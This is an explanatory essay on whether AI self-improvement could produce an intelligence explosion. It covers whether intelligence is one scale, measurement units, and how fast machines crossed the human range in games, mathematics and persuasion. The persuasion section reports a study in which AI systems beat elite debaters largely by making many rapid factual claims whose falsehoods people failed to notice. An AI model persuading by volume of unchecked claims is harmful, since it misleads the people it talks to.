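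An acceleration might be hard to recognise at first. Some observers saw one in the unusually high capability score that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview. The technology writer Ramez Naam converted that score to the scale used for public scores and found a less impressive jump, although he did the conversion with Claude, which may have made mistakes. Mythos Preview also seems to be larger than Anthropic's earlier models, and a company can't keep increasing model size by that much. Todd concludes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

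More complete records would help, but they might not settle the question. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Ord gives a mathematical reason. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, ability would be about 310 times higher after a year but would never become infinite. The first three months of growth would not show how long the pattern would last. He suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the loop was getting shorter.

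## Whether intelligence is a single scale

To say that an AI system's ability grew by 10% in a month is to treat that ability as a single number. The growth models do the same, and so does the popular picture in which machines pass a mouse, an average person and then Einstein. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model of intelligence and reject it. They point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a way to rank systems from less to more intelligent.

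If intelligence has no single scale, "human-level" and "superhuman" are not successive levels, and it is unclear what it would mean for a machine that equals people to lead to one that exceeds them.

### Two systems and three abilities

Suppose that two AI systems have the following scores out of 100.

| | Mathematics | Vision | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| System B | 60 | 80 | 60 |

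A is better at mathematics, and B is better at the other two. These scores alone don't determine which system is more intelligent. To rank them, somebody has to decide how much each ability counts, by choosing three positive weights that add up to 1:

total = w₁ × mathematics + w₂ × vision + w₃ × memory

With equal weights, A scores 60 and B scores about 67. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A scores 72 and B scores 64, so the order reverses. A scores higher whenever 30w₁ is greater than 40w₂ + 10w₃. If vision and memory count equally, this means mathematics must have more than about 45% of the weight.

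The same problem arises with any two systems if each is better than the other at something. Either system will score higher overall if nearly all the weight goes to an ability at which it is better.

The result of weighting abilities equally depends on how somebody has divided them up. If the test replaced its mathematics score with separate scores for algebra, geometry and statistics, and each system did as well at all three as it did at mathematics, there would be five abilities instead of three, and equal weights would give A 72 and B 64. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that every such scheme is arbitrary. One model might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, they write, while another, about as plausible, gave a very different figure. A more complicated formula, such as one that penalises incompetence at important tasks, has the same problem, because somebody still has to choose the penalty.

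Some comparisons don't need weights, though. Suppose System C scores 95 in mathematics, 85 in vision and 65 in memory. It beats A and B in all three, so it has the highest total whatever the positive weights. Mathematicians say that C dominates the others.

A superintelligence, as usually defined, would be far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. If a machine scores 50 points more than a person at 99 abilities and 50 points less at one, the person has the higher weighted average only if that one ability carries more than half of the total weight. The choice of weights therefore matters a great deal to a claim that a machine roughly equals people, but much less to a claim that it is superintelligent.

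### Dimensions and trade-offs

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the best-known version of the objection in 2017. He argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, which nobody has a scientific way to do. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is worse than people at most other things. Kelly expects AI to produce many kinds of minds that are "extra-human", meaning outside human experience but not necessarily above it.

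Kelly is right about the animals, but his conclusion doesn't follow. A machine that was better than every person at every kind of thinking would be smarter than humans in a clear sense, however many kinds there were. Kelly himself evidently thinks one mind can meaningfully be called greater than another, since his list of some two dozen possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still.

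His argument from trade-offs is better, because it suggests that no machine will ever dominate people. He says that engineers can't make one device the best at everything, and that a mind that tries to do everything will resemble a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none very well. After 200 years of industry, machines as a group beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

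Abilities trade off against each other when resources are fixed, but a system with more resources can be better at all of them. A lorry is slower than a racing car and weaker than a crane, yet it travels faster than any sprinter and carries more than any weightlifter because its engine produces far more power than a human body. Similarly, a machine that uses thousands of times as much power as a brain could be worse than specialised machines at every task and still be better than people at all of them.

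Software is also easier to combine than physical machinery. An engineer can't easily bolt a crane to a racing car, but a language model can call on a chess program whenever somebody wants a game. The combined system plays better than any person and needs only a little more storage space. Kelly could reply that some abilities are much harder to combine, and he may be right. A mind that considers every strange theory, for example, might be worse at finishing a project on time. But people face that trade-off too, and a laboratory could run some copies of a machine with one temperament and some with the other.

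### The human level as a landmark

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make three complaints about "human-level intelligence" as a standard:

- **It shifts.** People once regarded chess as a high point of human intellect, but stopped treating it as a test of intelligence after machines mastered it. The AI pioneer John McCarthy reputedly said, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."
- **It is vague.** Nobody knows how to set a machine's strengths against its weaknesses, which is the problem of weights again.
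- **It may be unprincipled.** Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so it isn't obvious why people should be the standard. People can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and a dolphin could hold such failures against them.

They also argue that ability depends on environment. A person in the deep sea or interstellar space would achieve almost none of their goals. A computer running a language model would also fail in a desert without electricity, and a self-driving car could not win a game of chess. No finite system could achieve every goal in every environment, so they treat general intelligence as a matter of degree along many dimensions.

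This is a good reason to doubt that a system has the same level of intelligence everywhere, but it matters less when two systems work in the same place. An AI laboratory has computers, electricity, a library of research and a steady supply of problems, and anyone can compare what a person and a machine achieve there. Kelly raises a more practical worry, which is that progress also requires experiments. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism", and says that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. The need for experiments limits what a superior machine could accomplish and how soon, but the machine would still be superior if it chose better experiments and learned more from them.

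The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to Chalmers's argument on similar grounds. He said that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers answers that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an intelligence explosion on that measure would still matter enormously. This seems right, because a machine that surpassed people at medicine, engineering and warfare would change the world even if choosing those skills as the measure reflected a human bias.

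The human level also has special importance in this argument because people still direct the design of AI systems. The point at which machines become better than people at directing that design is therefore a real threshold, even if nothing important happens when a machine matches people at spelling or recognising faces.

Even if intelligence is a single scale, a machine could surpass humans without being humanlike at any stage. A machine that rises smoothly from below the human level to above it has to pass that level, but its total could equal a person's while its strengths were quite different. Chilson and Schwitzgebel credit this point to the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls a system a "savant" if it far exceeds people in some areas and falls far short in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which sometimes mixes superhuman insight with surprising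 errors even within one subject.

If that is right, we can infer little about a machine's other abilities from a silly mistake or a brilliant answer. A person who couldn't count the letters in a word would probably be a poor mathematician, but a machine with the same weakness might not be.

### Is human intelligence general?

In December 2025 LeCun and Hassabis argued in public about whether even people have general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that the concept makes no sense, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. One of his examples was chess, where a good player has to explore a huge tree of possible moves and people have too little memory to do it well. He also said that people are general only in "the problems that we can imagine" (quoted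 in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided*, 2025).

Hassabis replied on the social network X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks brains and today's large AI models both come close to being such systems. He found it more remarkable that people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

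LeCun and three co-authors answered him in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that brains are even approximately universal computers. They add that, in any case, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

That part is tiny. A rule that gives a yes or no for every possible set of answers to 50 yes-or-no questions has to cover about 10^15 sets. Most such rules follow no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise the result for every set. At one a second, that would take a person about 36 million years.

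Hassabis and LeCun both have a point, because they use "general" differently. Hassabis means what a mind could learn with unlimited resources, much as Deutsch does when he argues that people are universal explainers. LeCun means what people can do with the brains they have. But nobody needs to learn a random list of 10^15 answers, and a machine that could would not seem much more intelligent for it. According to Fast Company, some of LeCun's critics say that people are still generalists in the ordinary sense, especially compared with a calculator.

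The disagreement has little bearing on whether machines can exceed people. If human intelligence is specialised, a machine could be better at everything in which people specialise, and if it is general, a machine could be general too, and faster. LeCun expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", as quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, an online discussion of his views. One commenter there pointed out that such machines would meet most people's definition of AGI. LeCun's chess example also supports the case for superior machines, since in it he traces a human weakness to a shortage of memory, which engineers can add to a computer.

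### Whether specialists would do better

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that engineers should stop aiming for generality. They rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method works best for every problem.

Suppose a program is given the first three digits of a sequence of 0s and 1s and has to guess the fourth. There are sixteen possible four-digit sequences. Each three-digit opening is followed by 0 in one of them and by 1 in another, so any rule for guessing is right for exactly eight of the sixteen. A program can do better than chance only if some sequences are more common than others and its rule tends to be right on the more common ones.

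The theorem is a serious obstacle to a machine that is best at every conceivable problem. It doesn't rule out one that beats people at every problem they actually face, because the world is full of patterns and some learners can be better than others at finding them. Brains need the right assumptions too, so the theorem gives them no advantage over machines.

They also argue that if engineers spread a fixed amount of computing over more tasks, each task gets less. Training a model on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, but it can make the model worse when they compete for its capacity. Their example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They think a machine built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would probably do neither as well as a specialist, unless it had specialised parts inside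 it.

That exception is important because a company could sell a collection of specialists as one product, and some large models already send each input to a few specialised groups of parameters. Customers would have superhuman help with almost everything, although no single program could do it all. The laboratory in Good's argument could likewise use one program to propose training methods, another to write code and a third to check results, and together they could design better AI systems than people can. Such a collection might need people to coordinate it, and Goldfeder and colleagues want engineers to design that coordination deliberately. But coordinating is also an intellectual task, so a machine might eventually do it better.

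Instead of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They believe machines can exceed people but see no reason for engineers to aim at the human level along the way. Programs that practise against themselves or search through huge numbers of possibilities can surpass people without imitating them.

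Measuring how fast a machine learns still requires deciding how much weight to give each task. If one machine learns languages in a day and surgery in a year, and another does the reverse, their ranking depends on which skill counts for more. Goldfeder and colleagues say that only useful tasks should count, but they leave the definition of "useful" to others.

### Why scores rise together

Critics of a single scale have to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Many psychologists explain this by a common factor called g, though the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that g is an artefact of the statistics. AI models show a similar pattern. In the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave to GPT-4 and GPT-5, the later model did at least as well in all ten areas and better in seven, so its total is higher whatever positive weights the areas are given.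 When newer models are better at nearly everything, a single index is a reasonable summary of ability, and how it is calculated hardly matters.

Language models' abilities can rise together because the models were trained in similar ways, rather than because the abilities share one underlying power. Suppose every pupil at a school takes the same lessons, but some leave after two years and others after ten. Their chemistry and history scores would be almost perfectly correlated, since both would depend on how long each pupil had stayed. A new pupil who studied only chemistry would not fit the pattern. Companies have mostly built language models by similar methods and from similar text, and each generation has usually had more training than the last. A company that changed the mix of training might get a model with quite different strengths and weaknesses.

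There are already reasons to expect mach ​ine abilities to be uneven. Training on automatically scored tasks improves mathematics and programming much more directly than judgment about which research questions are worth asking. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering but gave up on their best ideas too soon. A person with that much engineering skill would usually have better judgment.

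Language models can score above the human average on intelligence tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel say nobody should conclude from this that the models have reached human-level general intelligence. In people, skill at solving these puzzles may go with a broader ability to cope with new situations, but a machine can have the skill without that broader ability.

### One ability that improves itself

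Chalmers anticipated much of this and restated his argument without mentioning intelligence. He needs only two abilities, which he calls G and H. G is an ability that can amplify itself, such as skill at programming. H is something people care about, such as skill at scientific reasoning. His assumptions are:

- **People can make a start.** They can build a system with more G than they have.
- **G amplifies itself.** If one system has 10% more G than another, the best system it could create has at least 10% more G than the best the other could create.
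- **H depends on G.** However much H anyone wants, some large enough amount of G will bring it.

Suppose that people build a system with 1.1 times their own G. By the second assumption, that system can build one with at least 1.1 times its own G, and the next can do the same. After n generations, G is at least 1.1^n times the human level, so it passes a hundred times that level by the forty-ninth generation and a thousand times by the seventy-third. If a hundredfold increase in H required a thousandfold increase in G, H would reach a hundred times the human level by the seventy-third generation.

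Kelly's objection doesn't apply to the restatement, which works however many dimensions intelligence has. But the restatement shares two weaknesses with the original: the gains may shrink, and the series can't start from a machine that merely equals its designers.

The link between G and H is a new weak point in the restated argument. Chalmers lists things people might want from an explosion, including science, philosophy, peace and happiness. He thinks it more plausible that science would improve along with programming than that happiness would. He also suggests that intelligence might correlate with skill at calculation but much less with wisdom. A machine could then be superhuman at design but unwise about what to design, and calling both abilities "intelligence" would obscure the difference.

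Chalmers makes two points that reduce the worry. The abilities need to go together in only one type of system, provided that successive generations of that type keep improving. A machine also doesn't need to have H, as long as it can build something that does. A machine that was brilliant at designing AI systems but knew nothing about medicine could design another machine to be a doctor. This is a good reply for subjects where the designer can tell whether its creation works, but it is weaker for wisdom or political judgment, because a designer that lacked those abilities might not recognise them in a machine it made.

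G may not be a single ability either. AI research takes programming, mathematics, careful reading and good taste in problems, and two systems could differ in those just as Systems A and B do. But here, how much each ability counts is no longer a matter of opinion. If two systems each spend a year trying to produce a better model with the same computers, one will usually get further, which shows that its mixture of abilities was better for that purpose. The result might change with more computers or a harder problem, so no single ranking would hold in all circumstances. This comparison is still much more useful than one of general intelligence for judging whether machines will make better machines.

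### Measuring the same progress in different units

Even if everybody agreed on how to rank AI systems, they could still disagree about how far apart the systems were. Ord thinks far fewer people recognise this problem than recognise the disagreement over what intelligence is.

Chess ratings, in which every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten, show it clearly. Suppose a program starts level with a human opponent whose strength never changes, and gains 100 points a year. Ignoring draws, the program's progress looks like this:

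| Year | Program's lead in Elo points | Odds of beating the opponent | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same program, but its progress is steady in Elo points, exponential in odds of winning, and almost stopped in games won. Ord says that measures of overall AI progress have the same problem, so one natural scale might show increasing returns while another shows diminishing returns.

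Kelly looked for evidence that AI was improving exponentially and found none. When he asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil about this, Kurzweil told him that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so the levels arrive at a steady rate. Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an explosion. But whether steady progress through the levels amounts to an explosion depends on how much more a machine can do at each one, and counting the levels doesn't measure that.

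Changing the units, unlike changing the weights, never changes which of two systems ranks higher. But it can change whether growth looks faster or slower, which matters for Chalmers's proportionality thesis. If successive machines score 100, 110 and 121, each scores 10% higher than the last. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 2, 2.041 and 2.083, and the percentage gains shrink. Chalmers admits that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He replies that the measure should fit people's intuitive idea of intelligence, a reasonable but not very precise requirement.

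Ord finds that many changes of units do not affect whether growth is singular, meaning that ability becomes infinite by a certain date. If ability becomes infinite by that date on one scale, so does its logarithm. Growth can still be faster than exponential on one of these scales but not on the other. Ability measured on a scale with a maximum, like the percentage of games won, may never become infinite.

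A measure can therefore become infinite after only a small improvement. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. A system that fails at one task in ten averages ten tasks per mistake, and one that fails at one in a thousand averages a thousand. If the second system stops making mistakes, its average becomes infinite, though its success rate has only risen from 99.9% to 100%. Ord compares this to an early mathematical description of black holes, which had an infinity at the edge that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

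METR's time horizon is roughly this kind of measure. A system with an infinite horizon would never fail at the sorts of task in METR's test, but it might still be unable to learn on the job, need far more examples than a person to pick up a new skill, or lack the creativity to do original research. Another system might also be much more capable at the same sorts of task, solving far harder ones with much less computing power.

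## How machines have passed human performance in particular fields

Chess and draughts have agreed ways of keeping score, so we can roughly date when machines overtook people at each game without first defining intelligence. These dates help test two ideas behind the expectation that machines that reach human level will soon exceed it. One is that ordinary and outstanding people are so close together on the full scale of minds that a machine would soon get from one level to the other. The other is that machines keep improving once they match the best people.

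### The village idiot and Einstein

In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky argues that human intelligence spans a narrow range. He draws a long scale with a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end. He puts the idiot and Einstein close together because their brains have nearly the same design, and a chimp's differs from both far more than they differ from each other. In everyday life, he writes, intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein because people deal socially only with other people. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

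In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes how a machine might take ten years to get from a mouse's level to a chimp's, another ten to reach an average person's, and then only a day to reach Einstein's. He found this convincing until he saw figures from AI Impacts, a research group that had looked up how long machines actually took to go from average to top human performance in particular fields.

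Machines took about half a century to cross the range of human performance in chess, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The table shows the group's dates for four fields.

| Field | Beginner's level | Level of the best people | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
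| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

For StarCraft, a strategy video game, AI Impacts gives about twenty years, and that was only to reach a high professional level.

Progress in computer chess also doesn't seem to have slowed when programs passed the world champion. The top program's Elo rating rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, a gain of about 43 points a year. The 2006 rating was higher than any person has ever had. By 2020 the top program's rating was 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006. The rating for 1957 is little better than a guess.

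### When to start the clock

These times depend heavily on which events mark the start and end. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, nine years before a program had the higher rating. AI Impacts uses the later date because winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall.

How long a machine takes to pass the best human depends on the level it starts from. A professional chess player has a rating of about 2200. At 43 points a year, a program would need about 16 years to get from there to the human record of 2882, compared with 49 years from beginner's level. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* reports that in the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, machines took only two or three years to go from the level of a lesser champion to beating the best player. These shorter times are more relevant to the argument about machines that design machines, because that argument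 starts from a machine as good as expert researchers.

In image recognition, the estimate of when machines entered the human range depends on which people were tested. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) concerns a test in which the player sees a picture and gets five guesses at what it contains. The group tested five untrained people, drawn from its staff and their friends. Their median accuracy was 81%, which a program called AlexNet beat in 2012. If the group had used its best tester's score of 89% as the baseline, the crossing of the human range would have started a year or two later and taken even less time. The figure for trained people comes from a single person, who practised on several hundred pictures and then made errors on 5.1% of the test. Few people spend years learning to sort pictures into a thousand categories, so nobody knows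 how well someone with that much practice would score.

*AI Performance on Human Tasks* was an independent attempt to measure how long machines took to cross the range of human performance on more tasks. Some of these crossings had no starting point to measure from, because the programs were only ever tested against experts.

The time machines took to pass human performance also depends on whether we count the research or only the training. AlphaGo Zero needed only three days of training, but researchers had worked on Go programs for decades before they found its method. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a forum discussion of these figures, excludes such training times because the first programs to play at a weak human level were decades older. Its author admits that the training times might still be a better guide to the future. A machine equal to an average researcher might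 pass the best researchers within months if it needed only more training by a known method, but the decades of research are a better comparison if it needed a new one.

### Similar brains, different abilities

The half-century machines took to cross the gap in chess doesn't necessarily contradict Yudkowsky's claim that the gap is tiny. His claim is about the design of brains, and a small difference in design might produce a large difference in chess scores. AI Impacts adds that on many tasks the best people are many times better than mediocre ones. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100.

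AI Impacts also explains why we can learn so little about machines from this variation in human ability. Every generation of people carries new harmful mutations, and some of them presumably affect the brain. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it work worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. So people would differ in ability whether or not it was easy to improve on the best of them.

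Alexander suggests that chess may be a misleading test because brains did not evolve for it. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds an extremely slow one out of blocks inside the game. Someone who plays chess badly may be using a powerful brain in a similar way. The range of human ability could then be wide in chess but narrow in the things brains do naturally.

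But driving relies on seeing and moving, which brains do naturally, and the range of human skill seemed wide there too. When Alexander wrote, he had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers.

### Slowing down near the human level

Progress in driving does seem to have slowed within the human range. Alexander thought self-driving cars already reacted faster than people and got lost less, but did worse in strange conditions, such as ice or an animal running into the road. Events like these are rare, so a program has few examples to learn from, yet a driverless car has to handle nearly all of them. The slowdown therefore probably came from the shortage of data and from the methods of the time, which needed many examples. It didn't last, since driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities.

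In image recognition, the test itself was probably the main reason progress appeared to slow. The best program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 4.5% in 2015, and more slowly after that, with only 4.5 points left to fall. Researchers later found that several per cent of the test's labels were wrong, so some of the remaining errors came from the labels rather than the programs. The graph would have flattened at about the same place even if the programs had gone on improving as fast as before.

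Draughts limits how far a program can outperform the best human players. In 1994 a program called Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew with pancreatic cancer, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). In 2007 computer scientists proved that neither side can force a win from the opening position, so even a perfect program can only draw with a person who makes no mistakes, and the best players were already close to making none. Programs can still get better at beating weaker players.

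None of these slowdowns came from a general barrier at the human level, but they show that progress can flatten there for ordinary reasons. Two of those reasons, scarce examples and a lack of good tests, could also affect research.

### Mathematics since July 2025

Mathematics has moved much faster than chess did. FrontierMath, run by Epoch AI, is a collection of mostly unpublished problems whose answers a computer can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems. To write each one, a professor or postdoctoral researcher typically spent several weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question. Epoch AI warned at the time that some might remain unsolved by AI for decades. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news article from 量子位, reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that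 no AI had solved.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | about 38% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |

In November 2025, Epoch AI began allowing models ten times as many tokens on its FrontierMath benchmark because the models kept running out (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*). In June 2026, it corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 others (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026).

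The corrections can't explain the whole rise, though. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved about 18 of the 48 unpublished problems. Even if Epoch AI changed or removed none of those 18, and the model would have solved all 12 of the corrected problems, it would have scored 30 out of 41, or 73%. OpenAI reports a score of 97.6% for Astra, which corresponds to 40 out of 41.

OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that the company could see 28 of the 48 unpublished problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. If this access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the 28.

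Tier 4 has no human score for comparison. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days, so Astra would probably beat any one person on the whole set. But it may be no better than each problem's author in that author's field. The test checks only the final answer, which a model can sometimes find without a proof. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that AI systems used to look for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

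The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, requires proofs. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The contest's markers graded DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its solutions, so its claim had weaker support. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had scored 28, one point short of gold. Many teenagers scored as well as the 2025 models or better, so the models had reached the top of the human range in that contest but had not exceeded it.

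### Problems that nobody has solved

Astra did much worse on questions without known answers, which are the kind research mathematicians work on. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 unsolved problems, chosen from a list of 652 connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had a budget of $300 per problem and had to produce a proof or disproof that a computer could check line by line. Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

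No mathematician had solved any of the 68 problems when the test began, so Astra's score of 3% doesn't put it below the human level. However, people had not necessarily tried hard at all of the problems, and would certainly solve some with enough time.

More expensive attempts seem to achieve more. OpenAI announced in September that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, reportedly using as many as 10,000 agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. In October it released hundreds more manuscripts written by AI. Mathematicians don't yet know how many of the proofs are correct. Adamczewski and Bloom explain why such announcements are weak evidence of a model's ability. Companies seldom publish their failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate. They often don't disclose the cost or how much human mathematicians helped,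 and part of a solution may already exist in the literature.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that correct proofs by machines would show that they are about to surpass mathematicians. He argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that the creative core of mathematics lies in new concepts. Niels Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois later explained why, using the symmetries of the solutions. His ideas transformed algebra, while mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof. Klainerman asks what score an AI system could maximise to invent calculus.

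Training on proofs rewards a model for reaching the result, not for finding concepts that others can use. But good concepts often make proofs shorter, so a machine might come up with some while looking for proofs. Klainerman offers no test for whether a machine has done so. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing definitions. Present evidence doesn't settle whether he or Klainerman is right.

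### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison of machines with a range of people. The researchers ran four experiments with almost 19,000 typed conversations. In three of the experiments, each participant, a member of the public, rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something else.

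| Persuader | Average change in rating |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| The most persuasive tenth of 1,154 people in a tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points, more than the 3.6 points by which they beat ordinary people. On this measure, the range of human ability looks narrow, as Yudkowsky would expect, and machines perform well above the top of it.

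As coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. Their average rose by only about a point, which could have been chance.

The AI systems' advantage over the coached debaters came mostly from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while an AI system wrote 294 words in under a second. It also made about three times as many factual claims per conversation as it did when the researchers slowed it down. When it was limited to human speed and human-length messages, its advantage disappeared. In Bostrom's terms, this was closer to a speed superintelligence than a quality one. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were very bad at noticing which claims were false.

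In the fourth experiment, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7. When the researchers asked again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Everyone in the study was a paid volunteer talking to a stranger by text, so a politician speaking in person, or a friend, might do better against a machine.

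Forecasting seems to be at an earlier stage. In late 2025, language models predicted events more accurately than the median member of the public in tests with real questions, but less accurately than superforecasters. The models were improving quickly, so that comparison may be out of date.

### Where the same systems lag

Models that can solve research-level mathematics still have difficulty with long tasks. OpenAI's agents often need help even with tasks that take a few hours. Small errors matter more as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, would finish a ten-step task about 90% of the time but a 200-step task only 13% of the time. A small gain in reliability, or learning to notice mistakes, can therefore let an agent complete much longer tasks.

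Models have improved much less at learning from experience than at mathematics, and GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at storing long-term memories. Engineers can give a model notes from its earlier work, but a person or a program has to write good ones.

Progress in physical work has been slow too. AI Impacts quotes an old estimate by the roboticist Aaron Dollar that robots' ability to grasp and handle objects had come less than 1% of the way to the human level in twenty years. Robots have improved since then, but they can't practise with real objects as quickly as a Go program can play against itself, which it can do millions of times. Each attempt to handle a real cup takes as long as the physical movement, and some attempts break the cup. Simulations are faster, but they don't reproduce every detail of how real objects slip and bend.

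### From single fields to general ability

The crossing times come mostly from board games, as AI Impacts points out, and researchers chose those games partly because they are easy to score. Their average is therefore weak evidence about abilities that nobody knows how to measure. Fast crossings may also be more common now, because chess programs depended on methods useful mainly for chess, whereas a better language model often improves at mathematics, programming and persuasion together.

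General ability also depends on the fields where machines improve most slowly, such as learning on the job. Alexander suggests that machines often seem to stay near the human level because they are far above it at some parts of a task and far below it at others. He still finds it surprising that the average so often falls within the human range.

In all these fields, people did most of the work of improving the machines. AI Impacts accepts that its crossing times would be a poorer guide if machines took over that work, because they might then improve much faster. A world-champion chess program can't design a better chess program, so fifty years of chess ratings contain no example of the process Good described.

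Alexander ends with a possibility in which the human range is wide but machines would probably still cross it quickly. People may be so far beyond other animals that there is plenty of room for differences among them. If so, evolution must have increased intelligence enormously in a few million years, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. He admitted that AI progress didn't look like that when he wrote, because every better chess program took a great deal of work. Language models fit the comparison better, since companies have improved them in many subjects at once by using more computing power and data, though each increase has cost far more than extra hydrogen.
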